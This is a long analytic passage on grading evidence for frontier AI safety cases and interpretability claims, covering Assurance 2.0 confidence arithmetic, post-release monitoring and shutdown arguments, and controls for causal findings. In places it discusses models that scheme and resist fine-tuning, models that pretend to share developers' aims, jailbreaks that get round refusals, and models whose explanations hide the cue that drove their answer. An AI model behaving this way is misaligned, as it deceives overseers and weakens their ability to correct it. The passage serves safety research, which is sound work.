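Strict grading can fail too, because a grade that nearly every claim shares doesn't separate them. The standard measure of information shows how much is lost. For grades that occur with probabilities p, it is:

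information = the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the grades

If graders use four grades equally often, each grade carries 2 bits of information. If they give "low" to 90% of claims and divide the rest evenly among the other three grades, a grade carries only about 0.63 bits on average.

Medicine has moved some way in this direction. In the study of US medical societies, only 10% of recommendations had strong evidence, and 36% had no evidence rating. Some panels avoid the scale. *Analysis of European Association of Urology Guidelines 2023* cites a study of American urology guidelines in which 46.3% of recommendations were labeled "expert opinion" or "clinical principle" instead of being given an evidence-based rating.

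If database curators labelled every doubtful enzyme only by its superfamily, they would remove most of the errors that Schnoes and colleagues found, but they would also remove many correct and useful labels. Schnoes and colleagues leave individual scientists to decide how much confidence they need.

Overly strict grades may even encourage inflated recommendations. A panel that has to advise doctors may stop treating a "very low" grade as a reason for restraint if nearly every option has one. This could explain the Irish panels' 60 strong recommendations based on very low-certainty evidence, but so could the number of emergencies they covered.

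Graders could keep the low grade and state the reason for it. Relaxing the standard until more claims pass would restore the original problem. A developer who reads "Low, because the only test had a small token limit" knows what to do next, and other readers can distinguish that claim from one graded low because every test of it failed.

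## Safety cases and the combination of confidence

A release decision rarely depends on one claim. To argue that Model A poses no unacceptable cyber risk, its developer has to combine claims about test scores, real attackers and the company's emergency plans, some better supported than others. Even if every claim had a reliable grade, someone would still need to work out how much confidence the whole argument deserves. Safety engineers have been proposing methods for calculating this since the 1990s, and they still disagree about whether any of the methods works.

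### How engineers write safety arguments

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) presents a safety argument as a diagram. A "goal" states a claim, a "strategy" explains how the developer breaks a goal into smaller ones, and a "solution" points to evidence such as a test report. Other symbols record context, assumptions and justifications. By 2014, three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Weaver, Despotou and colleagues explain in *Combining Software Evidence* that a structured notation helps developers see why they need each piece of evidence and helps reviewers see whether the evidence is complete.

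Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), the notation that Goemans and colleagues used for their hacking template, has fewer symbols. Developers build an argument from a few standard blocks. A decomposition block splits a claim into parts, a substitution block replaces a claim with one that is easier to check, and an evidence incorporation block connects a claim to data. Each block can have a side-claim, which states the condition under which the step is valid. For Model A, the step from practice tasks to real attacks needs the side-claim that the tasks resemble real attacks.

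People mostly read GSN and CAE as diagrams. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), a standard from the Object Management Group, is a machine-readable format that can store arguments written in either. Users can define their terms and mark a claim as assumed, in need of support, or defeated. SACM also has records for artefacts, activities, participants and techniques, which serve much the same purpose as the entities, activities and agents in PROV.

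| What a reader needs | Biomedical evidence record | GSN | CAE | SACM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim | Proposition built from shared identifiers | Goal, in English | Claim, in English | Claim, with optional defined terms |
| The evidence | Evidence items | Solution | Evidence | Artefact |
| Why the evidence supports the claim | No separate field for assumptions | Strategy, assumption, justification | Argument and side-claim | Inference links and assumed claims |
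| Where the evidence came from | Provenance | No dedicated field | No dedicated field | Activities, participants, techniques |
| Evidence against the claim | Direction: "disputes" | Only in a recent extension | Defeaters, which Assurance 2.0 adds | A marker for counter-evidence |
| A grade | Strength | None | None | None |

In a biomedical format such as GA4GH's, an evidence line can record that a test moderately supports a claim, but it may omit what has to be true for the test to be relevant. A diagram in a safety notation such as GSN can show that assumption clearly, but it can also use the same circle for a careful test and a careless one.

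### Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 is a method for building and checking safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, describe three layers of assessment:

1. Reviewers check the logic. Each claim must follow from the claims below it and the side-claim, and the evidence at the bottom must be strong enough to accept.
2. Reviewers look for defeaters. The developer has to refute each one or show that the doubt it leaves poses negligible risk.
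3. Only then may reviewers estimate their confidence as a number, if a number would be useful.

The method's manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), has developers record the defeaters and their treatment in the safety case itself, so readers can see which objections somebody considered. Defeaters come in three kinds, which for Model A might be:

- **Rebutting:** another team gets the March version to find a serious vulnerability, so the claim looks false.
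- **Undermining:** the settings blocked the connection to 50 of the 60 target systems, so the evidence is bad.
- **Undercutting:** the test was sound, but the tasks don't resemble real attacks, so the result doesn't support the claim.

A claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. The rule is strict, but it stops a developer from averaging away a serious objection.

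Assurance 2.0 also separates how probable a claim is from how much the evidence contributed. Suppose a reviewer was 90% sure that Model A lacked hacking skills before the test and 92% sure afterwards. The claim is probable, but the test added only two percentage points. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, as one measure of this contribution, the logarithm of the same odds multiplier that the points for genetic variants are based on.

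### Seven components and one number

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to the template by Goemans and colleagues. It focuses on the claim that the model poses no risk of novel kinds of cyberattack. Evaluators can't test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on monitoring after release.

Barrett and colleagues expanded this into a hypothetical argument. If a new kind of attack appeared, the company would take the model offline within seven days, and no such attack would do more than $1 billion of damage in that time. The seven-day claim rests on three smaller claims, each with its own evidence and side-claim. A final side-claim is that staff carry out the three steps in order and without delay. All the probabilities are invented for illustration:

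| Claim | Claim, given the evidence | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Staff update the safety case within 5 more days | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The company takes the model offline within 1 day of the safety claim becoming false | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| The steps follow one another without delay | – | 0.8 |

There are two obvious defeaters. Some new kinds of attack have gone unnoticed for many weeks, and executives under commercial pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure.

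Barrett and colleagues combined the seven numbers with two rules from earlier work on Assurance 2.0. The product rule multiplies them:

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17

The sum-of-doubts rule adds up each component's doubt, which is 1 minus its probability, and subtracts the total from 1:

1 − (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2) = −0.5

A probability can't be negative, so the confidence is 0. Neither result would justify a release. To reach about 95%, all seven components need a probability of about 99.3%:

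- **Product:** 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952
- **Sum of doubts:** 1 − (7 × 0.007) = 0.951

It is hard to see how anybody could be 99.3% sure that executives would shut down a profitable product within a day. A full safety case would also have more components than this fragment. If it had 100, each at 99.3%, the product rule would give about 50% confidence in the whole case.

The rules also usually lower the calculated confidence when a developer replaces one vague claim with five precise ones, even though the argument has become easier to check. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors raise the result to compensate, but Barrett and colleagues point out that these adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

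The calculation is more useful for deciding what to investigate next. In the example, refuting the defeater about slow detection would raise confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, while refuting the one about shutdowns would raise it only to 0.20. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking defeaters by the size of this effect, how likely each is to be valid, and how much work it would take to check.

### A panel of fifty simulated experts

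One established way to get these probabilities is the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and gave them 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. The panel had up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points.

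They first tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, even though the humans had more recent information. Calibration alone is a weak test, because if 40% of such events happen, a forecaster who answers "40%" every time is perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. The panel's answers were less extreme than the humans' answers.

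Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely eight defeaters in the hacking template were to be valid:

| Defeater | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Cyber risks change faster than monitoring can follow | 71% |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a model down | 67% |
| Serious attacks may stay secret | 69% |
| Evaluators under pressure may choose biased tasks | 66% |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
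| Developers have a limited view of how others enhance the model | 62% |
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| The model schemes and resists fine-tuning | 19% |

If the eight were independent, the chance that none of them was valid would be about 0.03%. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to deal with most of them through further work, so this figure doesn't apply to a finished safety case.

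The estimates varied little over ten runs, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 points. Barrett and colleagues consider this a strength, but copies of one model can all make the same mistake, whatever roles they play. Seven of the eight estimates fall between 62% and 73%, which could mean that the panel gave a default answer to anything that sounded plausible. The final average also gives more weight to simulated experts whose estimates changed least between rounds, which favors any that ignored the discussion.

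### Dependent claims and multiple arguments

Only the product rule assumes that the components are independent, although Barrett and colleagues write that both rules do. The sum-of-doubts rule gives a lower limit on the probability of the whole argument, however the components are related. The argument can't be more probable than its least probable component, because it needs all of them.

| How the failures are related | Barrett's example | Seven components at 99.3% |
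|---|---|---|
| They coincide as rarely as possible | 0% | 95.1% |
| They are independent | 17% | 95.2% |
| They coincide as often as possible | 60% | 99.3% |

Dependence between components changes the combined probability by a few percentage points when the components are strong, but when they are weak, the combined probability could be almost anywhere from near zero to above one half. If one overworked team handles detection, revision and shutdown, failures in the three steps will tend to occur together, so the chance that all three succeed is higher than the product of their individual probabilities. This is no reason to prefer an overworked team, since overwork should also lower each of those probabilities.

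The effect reverses when several arguments support the same claim and any one of them might be enough. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of software that must contain no unreachable code, which is code that should never run but might do so after a fault. Testing makes an engineer 95% confident of this, and an automatic analysis of the code makes her 90% confident. If the two methods fail independently, she can multiply the doubts:

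0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 99.5% confidence

Independence matters much more when methods are less reliable. Two arguments that each give 49% confidence combine to 74% if they are independent. The total stays at 49% if both dispel exactly the same doubts, and rises to 98% if they dispel entirely different ones.

Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply the result by their confidence in the side-claim that the methods are diverse and independent. At 90%, the 99.5% falls to 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. A second argument shouldn't make the engineer less confident. If the methods turn out to overlap completely, she still has the 95%, so a better estimate would be:

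(0.9 × 99.5%) + (0.1 × 95%) ≈ 99%

A third rule, for claims about separate hazards, averages the confidence in each claim, weighted by the hazard's share of the risk. Suppose 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from another and 10% from everything else, and confidence in the three parts is 90%, 95% and 80%. The weighted average is 90.5%.

With these new rules available, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the product and the sum of doubts for general use, because the results are nearly always very low and hardly depend on how the argument works. They make an exception for Barrett's seven-day claim, since every step in it has to succeed.

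### Objections to quantified confidence

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a NASA report, examined 12 methods and found cases where nine of them gave implausible answers. Graydon and Holloway couldn't construct fair tests for the other three. They mostly made small changes to the inventors' own examples, so that the inputs would be hard to dismiss as unreasonable.

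In one example, a system had 21 hazards, and there was good evidence that the developer had dealt with each one. The method gave a score of 0.80 to the claim that the system was safe. Graydon and Holloway then replaced the evidence for one hazard with evidence that strongly suggested the developer had not dealt with it. The score fell only to 0.77, because the good evidence about the other hazards outweighed this new evidence. When they next described 19 of the hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the score dropped to 0.08.

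Other methods failed in different ways:

- One gave 90% confidence in safety when the assessor was almost certain that the list of hazards was complete, and 86% when the assessor was almost certain that it wasn't.
- One considered how often failures occur separately from how bad they are. It gave the same answer for a system whose worst failures are extremely rare and one whose worst failures are the most frequent.
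- One asked whether there was information about the competence of the staff. A long record of incompetence would count as a yes.

Graydon and Holloway accept that a method may fail in a few odd cases and still be accurate in most, but they want experiments to show it, and they found very little evidence of that kind. The inventors of one method tested it on 31 master's students and used the same data to set up the method and to assess it. Another group asked 21 safety experts whether its method would make assessments more accurate, and 13 said it would.

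Another defence is that decision-makers need some measure of confidence and that a systematic method is better than none. But a systematic method can still be inaccurate, and Graydon and Holloway answer that a figure of unknown quality can be worse than a plain judgement because people trust numbers more.

Both words and numbers can mislead decision-makers about risk. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials interpreted an assessment of a "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. They also acknowledge that managers relied on overconfident risk figures before the Challenger disaster, although engineers had serious concerns.

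Bloomfield and Rushby maintain that their new method isn't vulnerable to Graydon and Holloway's examples. Much of the protection must come from checking the logic first. Suppose a system has 21 equally important hazards, with 99% confidence that the developer has dealt with each of the first 20 and 5% confidence for the last. The weighted average would be 94.5%, which hides the problem just as the older methods did. Under Assurance 2.0, the unresolved hazard should block the safety case before anybody calculates an average. This is a good reason never to report the average without the result of the logical check.

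Graydon and Holloway propose testing whether different people get similar results from a method, whether trivial changes to an argument leave the result unchanged, and whether systems with higher confidence have fewer accidents. Researchers have tried versions of the first and last tests on GRADE, with mixed results, but not on most of the methods for safety cases. In interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. Barrett and colleagues also report that the inventors of Assurance 2.0 recommend its probabilities mainly for less critical systems, so developers of the most dangerous AI models have the least reason to rely on them.

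### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a hot air duct. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the danger.

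In its safety case for the Nimrod, BAE Systems treated fuel leaks in the relevant part of the aircraft as improbable, although leaks were common in the ageing fleet. It also left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", without making this clear to its customer. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the safety case without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, an assumption that reduced the safety case to a paperwork exercise.

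Better records could have helped, but only if someone had used them. A link from "improbable" to the maintenance data would have let a reviewer compare the claim with the number of leaks, and under Assurance 2.0 the open hazards would have left the main claim unsupported. However, the people responsible for checking the safety case didn't do the checks that were already possible.

Haddon-Cave also warned that engineers who use GSN or CAE can start from the conclusion that a system is safe and then look for support. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that producing a safety case without this bias is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend appointing people inside and outside the company whose job is to find flaws, much as a prosecutor opposes a defence lawyer. They cite an outside review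 of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved said it helped that the reviewers had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

### New frameworks for AI

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, safety researchers at the University of York, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for frontier AI risk becoming "paper safety", documents that justify a decision someone has already made. Their main complaint is that developers mostly start these cases when a model is ready for release. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and its final tests are only part of the argument that it is safe. AI developers, by contrast, tend to argue that a finished model is safe because they tested it and found nothing seriously wrong.

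They also criticise the template by Goemans and colleagues for attaching evidence directly to the claim about novel cyberattacks, without an argument connecting the two. Barrett and colleagues had expanded the same claim, and their version shows how many assumptions the direct link left unstated.

To illustrate their alternative, Feakins and colleagues drew a GSN argument about two dangers: a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, and a model that helps people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each danger, the argument covers development, release and monitoring after release. Feakins and colleagues took the evidence from existing research, not one real model, so the example shows how to structure an argument but doesn't establish that any system is safe.

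The comparison with aircraft has limits. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* notes that developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, whereas aircraft engineers work from a specification. Careful decisions during development are still worth recording, but a reviewer can learn less from them about a finished AI system than about a finished aircraft, and so must rely more on tests.

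*A Structured Approach* offers reusable templates based on a review of 112 studies. It sorts claims into three types, arguments into five and evidence into seven, and adds patterns for common problems. One pattern covers systems that have no known right answer to test against, where a developer might argue that the AI is no riskier than the process it replaces. Another covers models that change after approval, sometimes because an outside supplier updates them without notice. It also proposes software to build safety cases, check them and keep approved versions in a shared registry.

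The types can overlap, so two developers might label the same argument differently. The paper's case study is a system that helps a government evaluate bids for contracts, which is a real use but far removed from catastrophic risk. One case study can show that people can fill in a template, but not that the template helps reviewers make better decisions.

The closest of these proposals to a machine-readable evidence unit is the Composable Assurance Framework, which Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, presented at a 2026 conference. Its basic record, a "Formal Safety Assertion", has six fields. For Model A, they might contain:

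| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | Cyber.VulnerabilityTasks |
| Description | Ability to find software vulnerabilities |
| Metric | Share of 60 practice tasks solved |
| Value | 0.05 |
| Evidence | Hash of the March version and a link to the test log |
| Context | No safeguards, 2.5 million tokens per attempt |

The record keeps the token limit with the result and identifies the exact model by its hash, but it has no field for a grade or for defeaters. A reader could easily mistake the precision of the measured value, 0.05, for strong evidence.

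Software then combines these records as developers combine components. Zhao's example is a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The collection starts with 8,000 documents at 95% accuracy, and the developer adds 2,000 at 80%. The software calculates the new accuracy as a weighted average:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

In Zhao's example, a monitoring program finds after release that the chatbot's error rate has risen from 2% to 5%. The software alerts the engineers because the rate is above 3%, and restores the previous version because it is also above 4%. Zhao assumed all of these numbers, and the example shows how the rules would work without measuring whether they make a real system safer.

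Two models that vote on an answer can be less accurate together than either is alone. If they are right 80% and 60% of the time under attack, Zhao suggests the lower figure, 60%, as a conservative estimate for the pair. But the models may make mistakes on different questions, so both could be right on as few as 40% of them (0.8 + 0.6 − 1). The pair's accuracy would then be 40% if it resolved every disagreement wrongly.

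For properties that are hard to measure, such as whether a system respects human values, Zhao proposes a review that an expert signs digitally. The software would block a release until the expert had signed. An expert could enter a grade of support in the same way, but Zhao does not specify how the expert should reach a judgement or who should check it.

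## Interpretability findings as graded evidence

An expert grading an interpretability finding would first need to know what kind of claim the experiment can support. Researchers write that a model "encodes" a concept, that some part of it "controls" a behaviour, or that they have found "the circuit" for a task, meaning the set of connected components that performs it. A developer could use any of these claims in a safety case, but each needs different evidence.

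### The causal ladder

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort such claims with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It places questions about cause and effect on three rungs, and evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. Their example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request:

| Rung | Question | A positive result supports | It doesn't support |
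|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go with refusal? | Researchers can predict refusal from this layer | The model computes refusal in this layer |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Editing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the edit will work against new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak worked, what change would have made the model refuse? | This edit would have caused refusal on this prompt | The same edit would work on other prompts |

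A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards.

Evidence of association often comes from a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict something from a model's activations. Suppose a probe predicts refusals with 95% accuracy. The layer might only register that a prompt mentions weapons, while a different part of the model decides whether to refuse. The probe shows that:

P(refusal | activations) ≠ P(refusal)

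To show that the layer affects refusal, researchers need a different result:

P(refusal | do(activations = new values)) ≠ P(refusal)

The "do" means the researchers set the activations themselves instead of waiting for prompts that produce them. They can switch a component off (ablation), copy activations from one run of the model into another (activation patching), or push the activations in a chosen direction (steering).

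The result of a successful intervention can still have other explanations. If patching a group of components makes the model refuse more often, those components are enough to shift its behaviour on average. But another group might have the same effect, and the model might still refuse without either group. Joshi and colleagues call a claim "identifiable" when the evidence rules out such alternatives.

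Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims in interpretability unverifiable at present. The answer to a counterfactual question depends on what the researcher holds fixed, and later layers may compensate for an edit to an earlier one. Counterfactuals should still be easier to test in interpretability than in medicine, because a researcher can rerun a model on the same prompt with one edit, whereas a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient.

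A rung, like the Gene Ontology's evidence codes, labels the type of evidence and not its quality. A probe result that ten teams have confirmed could warrant a higher grade than a patching result from one run on 20 prompts.

### How papers word their claims

To find out how often wording goes beyond method, Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot in which Claude Opus 4.5 extracted 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. (Their description of the data file lists 57 papers.) The model gave each claim one rung for its method and another for its wording. "Predicts" counted as association, "causally affects" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. One claim had no method to classify, which left 185:

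| Wording compared with method | Claims | Share | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No higher | 86 | 46.5% | An ablation that "degrades performance" |
| One rung higher | 76 | 41.1% | Patching that reveals "the circuit" |
| Two rungs higher | 23 | 12.4% | A probe that shows what a model "encodes" |

The wording was therefore too strong for the method in 53.5% of claims, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as in other parts of the papers, so a shortage of space in abstracts doesn't explain the overstatement. The rate averaged 64% in papers on circuits and 35% in papers on practical applications.

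These figures depend heavily on the annotator. Seven language models classified the same 186 claims using the same instructions, and the share they judged to have a gap ranged from 34% for DeepSeek V3 to 66% for Mistral Large. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the seven, found gaps in only 42% of claims when it worked from a fixed prompt, without the search tools and human oversight of the original session.

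Agreement among the seven annotators, measured by alpha, was 0.66 on the method's rung and 0.56 on the wording's rung. Joshi and colleagues had set a target of 0.6 in advance, so agreement on the wording fell short. Alpha for the annotators' confidence was 0.11, barely better than chance. The models may also share mistakes, since they all learned from the same literature. A check of 43 claims against the original papers found that 84% needed no correction. Most of the errors it caught concerned where in the paper a claim appeared, so the check only weakly tests whether "encodes" belongs on the top rung.

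Even Joshi and colleagues classify "encodes" inconsistently. Their annotation rules treat it as counterfactual, but their checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association. Under the checklist, a probe is enough to support a claim about what a model "encodes", so there is no gap. When Joshi and colleagues excluded gaps that rested only on conventional verbs or the word "the", the share fell to 47%.

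Strong wording can also accompany strong evidence. One paper in the pilot described an algorithm inside a model as fully reverse-engineered. That wording was one or two rungs above the paper's methods, but several groups have since replicated its findings. The annotators also put "may encode" on the same rung as "encodes". The pilot therefore measures how easily a hurried reader could take a claim too far. It doesn't measure how many claims are false, and Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to cite it as if it did.

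### Assumptions that papers leave out

A result can have alternative explanations however carefully the claim is worded. Lin and Liu (2026), in a paper also titled *Position*, want authors to state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which a result would support the causal claim. Patching, for example, assumes that the edit doesn't activate a pathway the model normally leaves unused. A well-known 2023 paper used patching to describe a circuit in the language model GPT-2 without stating this assumption. A year later, other researchers showed that patching can change a model's output through such a pathway.

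Sparse autoencoders break activations down into "features", which researchers hope correspond to single concepts. This method has its own assumption, that the features are the model's real building blocks. If they are, autoencoders of different sizes should find roughly the same ones. But in a 2025 study, about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

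Lin and Liu audited ten prominent papers that used four kinds of method:

- None had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions, and four stated none.
- None included a test that could have shown an assumption to be false, though three partly examined how sensitive their results were.
- Five used a performance score as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that connect the two, and three partly did so. The two that kept them separate were both studies of how interpretability methods fail.

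Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand and only one person coded them, so the audit can't show how common these omissions are. They then had two people code 30 papers. The coders' agreement (kappa) was only 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether it used a score in their place. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a score this way, depending on how Lin and Liu settled the disagreements.

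Lin and Liu report that none of the 30 papers in the larger audit had a dedicated section on assumptions, and they regard this result as robust. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't have found such a section if there had been one. The evidence that papers lack these sections therefore comes from the original ten papers.

### Controls that can defeat a finding

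*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a standard for testing assumptions and applies it to a question that matters for oversight: whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on whatever caused the answer or is a plausible story made up afterwards.

To get answers with a known cause, Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions, each with a sentence stating that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In the three main models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When the models explained their answers, they credited the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4% of cases. A model could use the expert's opinion internally without mentioning it, so its explanation alone doesn't show whether it did.

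Researchers often infer this kind of internal use from three sorts of result. Eftekharizadeh tested each against a control that should fail if the expert's choice really matters:

| Apparent evidence | Control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the expert's effect on the explanation | Random components of the same kind, from the same layers | The chosen components had 1.85 times the effect of the random ones, below the required 2 |
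| Copying activations from the answering stage changes the explanation | Activations from a run in which the expert named a different option | Almost the same change (0.194 and 0.189) |
| Erasing the pattern of activations that reveals the expert's choice changes the explanation | A pattern fitted in the same way, but with the expert's choices scrambled | In Llama-3.2-3B, the scrambled pattern produced 61–76% of the effect |

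The last result would have passed a more ordinary test that used only a random pattern as the control. In all three repetitions, erasing the real pattern had a clearly larger effect than erasing a random one with similar geometry. But the scrambled pattern showed that most of the effect came from the fitting procedure. The standard requires the control to produce less than half of the effect, with 95% confidence.

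A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed on one measure, but the size of the edits could explain the result. Edits along the real pattern were roughly three times as large as those along the scrambled pattern and 12 times as large as those along the random one. The effect was also only about 0.05% of what changing the expert's choice would have done. Eftekharizadeh kept the rule unchanged and reported the pass together with this problem.

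Under the standard, a failed control means only that the claim is "not established". The information could still affect the explanation by a route that the experiment didn't test. A database should therefore treat a failed control as a reason to give the claim a low grade, and never as a reason to give the opposite claim a high grade. All four models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show how frontier models explain themselves.

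### Claim graphs and automatic grades

To find out whether a finding has survived such tests, a reader may have to search later papers, forum posts and social media threads. For example, *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of how a small network performs an operation from abstract algebra. It took a third study to show that both were partly right.

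One proposal is an online platform where researchers would keep reviewing a finding after publication. Its main tool would be a claim dependency graph, in which a researcher links a claim to the reasons for it, which can be as specific as one plot in a paper. Each reason would link to further reasons, down to ones that the people in the debate are willing to accept. Researchers could mark links as weak or strong, and someone who disagrees could make a separate version of the graph. If an assumption turned out to be false or a dataset were withdrawn, the software would lower the scores of the claims that depend on it.

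Lan and colleagues suggest calculating those scores with probabilistic soft logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. Their example is the claim that a circuit is minimal, meaning it has no unnecessary parts. The software would use measurements, such as how much performance drops when researchers remove each connection, to infer how necessary each connection is and how close the circuit is to minimal. It would then convert the result into a letter grade from A to E.

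The basic arithmetic is simple. In standard soft logic, the truth value of "X and Y" is X + Y − 1, or 0 if that is negative. If "the circuit reproduces the behaviour" has a value of 0.9 and "every connection is necessary" has a value of 0.8, both together have a value of:

0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7

This is the sum-of-doubts rule from safety cases in another form, so a claim with many conditions can again end up at 0. Soft logic can reduce the problem by giving rules different weights, but the software needs examples with known answers to learn those weights. Lan and colleagues mention one possible source of examples, a benchmark of 86 partly artificial models whose circuits researchers know. Weights that work on those models might not suit a frontier model.

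The letter grade is also easy to misread as a rating of the evidence, when it describes the circuit. A circuit with a score of 0.95 is nearly minimal, but a certainty grade would have to indicate how sure anyone can be that the score is right.

### When a different metric overturns the result

Lan and colleagues use an invented study to show what a human auditor might catch. The study examines a hospital model that spots possible heart attacks in short descriptions of patients, and its evidence that certain components do the medical reasoning comes from patching. Auditors hold the model version and data fixed, read the prompts and the altered versions used for comparison, and reproduce the main plots. They find no problem until they check the study's measure of success, which was the probability that the model would answer "urgent".

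Some invented numbers show why this is a problem. Suppose patching one component has this effect:

| Model's next word | Before patching | After patching |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 20% | 28% |
| Not urgent | 30% | 42% |
| Anything else | 50% | 30% |

"Urgent" has gained 8 percentage points, so the component looks important. But the model still prefers "not urgent" by 3 to 2. The patch made it more likely to give one of the two answers without changing which it favoured. A better measure is the logit difference, the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers:

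ln(20/30) = ln(28/42) ≈ −0.41

In an invented audit of an interpretability study, several components have little or no measured effect, and some have a negative one. The auditors reject the study's main claim, although its other steps were sound. A grader who raised the grade because the plots were reproducible would have made the grade less accurate.

Very little of the proposal exists yet:

| Part | Status |
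|---|---|
| Checklist tool for claims about minimal circuits | Built, and demonstrated on one toy explanation |
| Claim dependency graphs | Described only |
| Soft-logic grades | Some of the terms defined, but no circuit graded |
| Heart-attack audit | Invented example |
| Reviewing platform | Proposed, with no users |

The checklist tool uses a language model to check whether a written explanation contains evidence on ten points. The toy explanation passed eight. It failed the other two because it didn't report whether the circuit stayed the same across different random starting points, or when the method had to choose between equally good connections. The tool checks only the text, so a bad experiment could pass if it were described well. The checklist also omits the choice of metric, so the tool would have missed the flaw in the heart-attack study.

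### Is it too early for standards?

Many researchers might object that interpretability is too young for fixed rules on grading evidence, because its methods change quickly, experts disagree about good practice, and such rules could discourage exploration. Lan and colleagues reply that they want drafts that anyone can revise, and that patching and steering are likely to last even if particular techniques don't. They add that the literature will be harder to organise if the field waits.

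Lin and Liu have a stronger reply because they ask for less. They would require researchers who make causal claims to state the assumptions their experiments already depend on, test at least one, and explain what would follow if it were false. Researchers can do this without agreeing on which assumptions are acceptable. Those who make no causal claim would be exempt.

The objection is more convincing against grades. Medicine went through more than a hundred rating systems before GRADE, so starting early does not guarantee a good standard. Lin and Liu's coders couldn't even agree reliably on whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions (kappa = 0.26). It would make sense to require disclosure now and treat any grades as provisional. Lin and Liu accept that authors might fill the new sections with boilerplate, as medical researchers have sometimes done with reporting checklists, and want reviewers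 to look for assumptions that an experiment could refute.

### One study, two evidence units

Eftekharizadeh's results for Llama-3.2-3B show what a provisional record might look like. A careless summary could state that the model "represents the expert's opinion when it explains itself". That sentence combines two claims with very different support. Most of the fields below come from the checklist by Joshi and colleagues, and the grades are illustrative:

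| Field | The information is present | The explanation depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Activations in an early layer reveal which option the expert named | Erasing this information, and not just making any similar edit, changes how the explanation begins |
| Estimand (the quantity measured) | How well the expert's choice predicts differences in activations on unseen questions | The shift in the model's next-word probabilities, as a share of the shift from changing the expert's choice |
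| Result | 0.955, where 1 is perfect | 0.28% (interval 0.22% to 0.35%) |
| Rung of method | Association | Intervention |
| Rung of wording | Association | Intervention |
| Scope | One model, multiple-choice questions, one wording of the expert's opinion | The same, with edits to one layer at one point in the text |
| Alternatives not excluded | The layer may simply carry the words of the prompt | The fitting procedure produces most of the effect, or the model reacts to whether the expert agrees with its answer |
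| Replication | Similar results in three other models (0.94 to 0.97), by the same author | No consistent effect in three other models, by the same author |
| Grade | Moderate | Very low |

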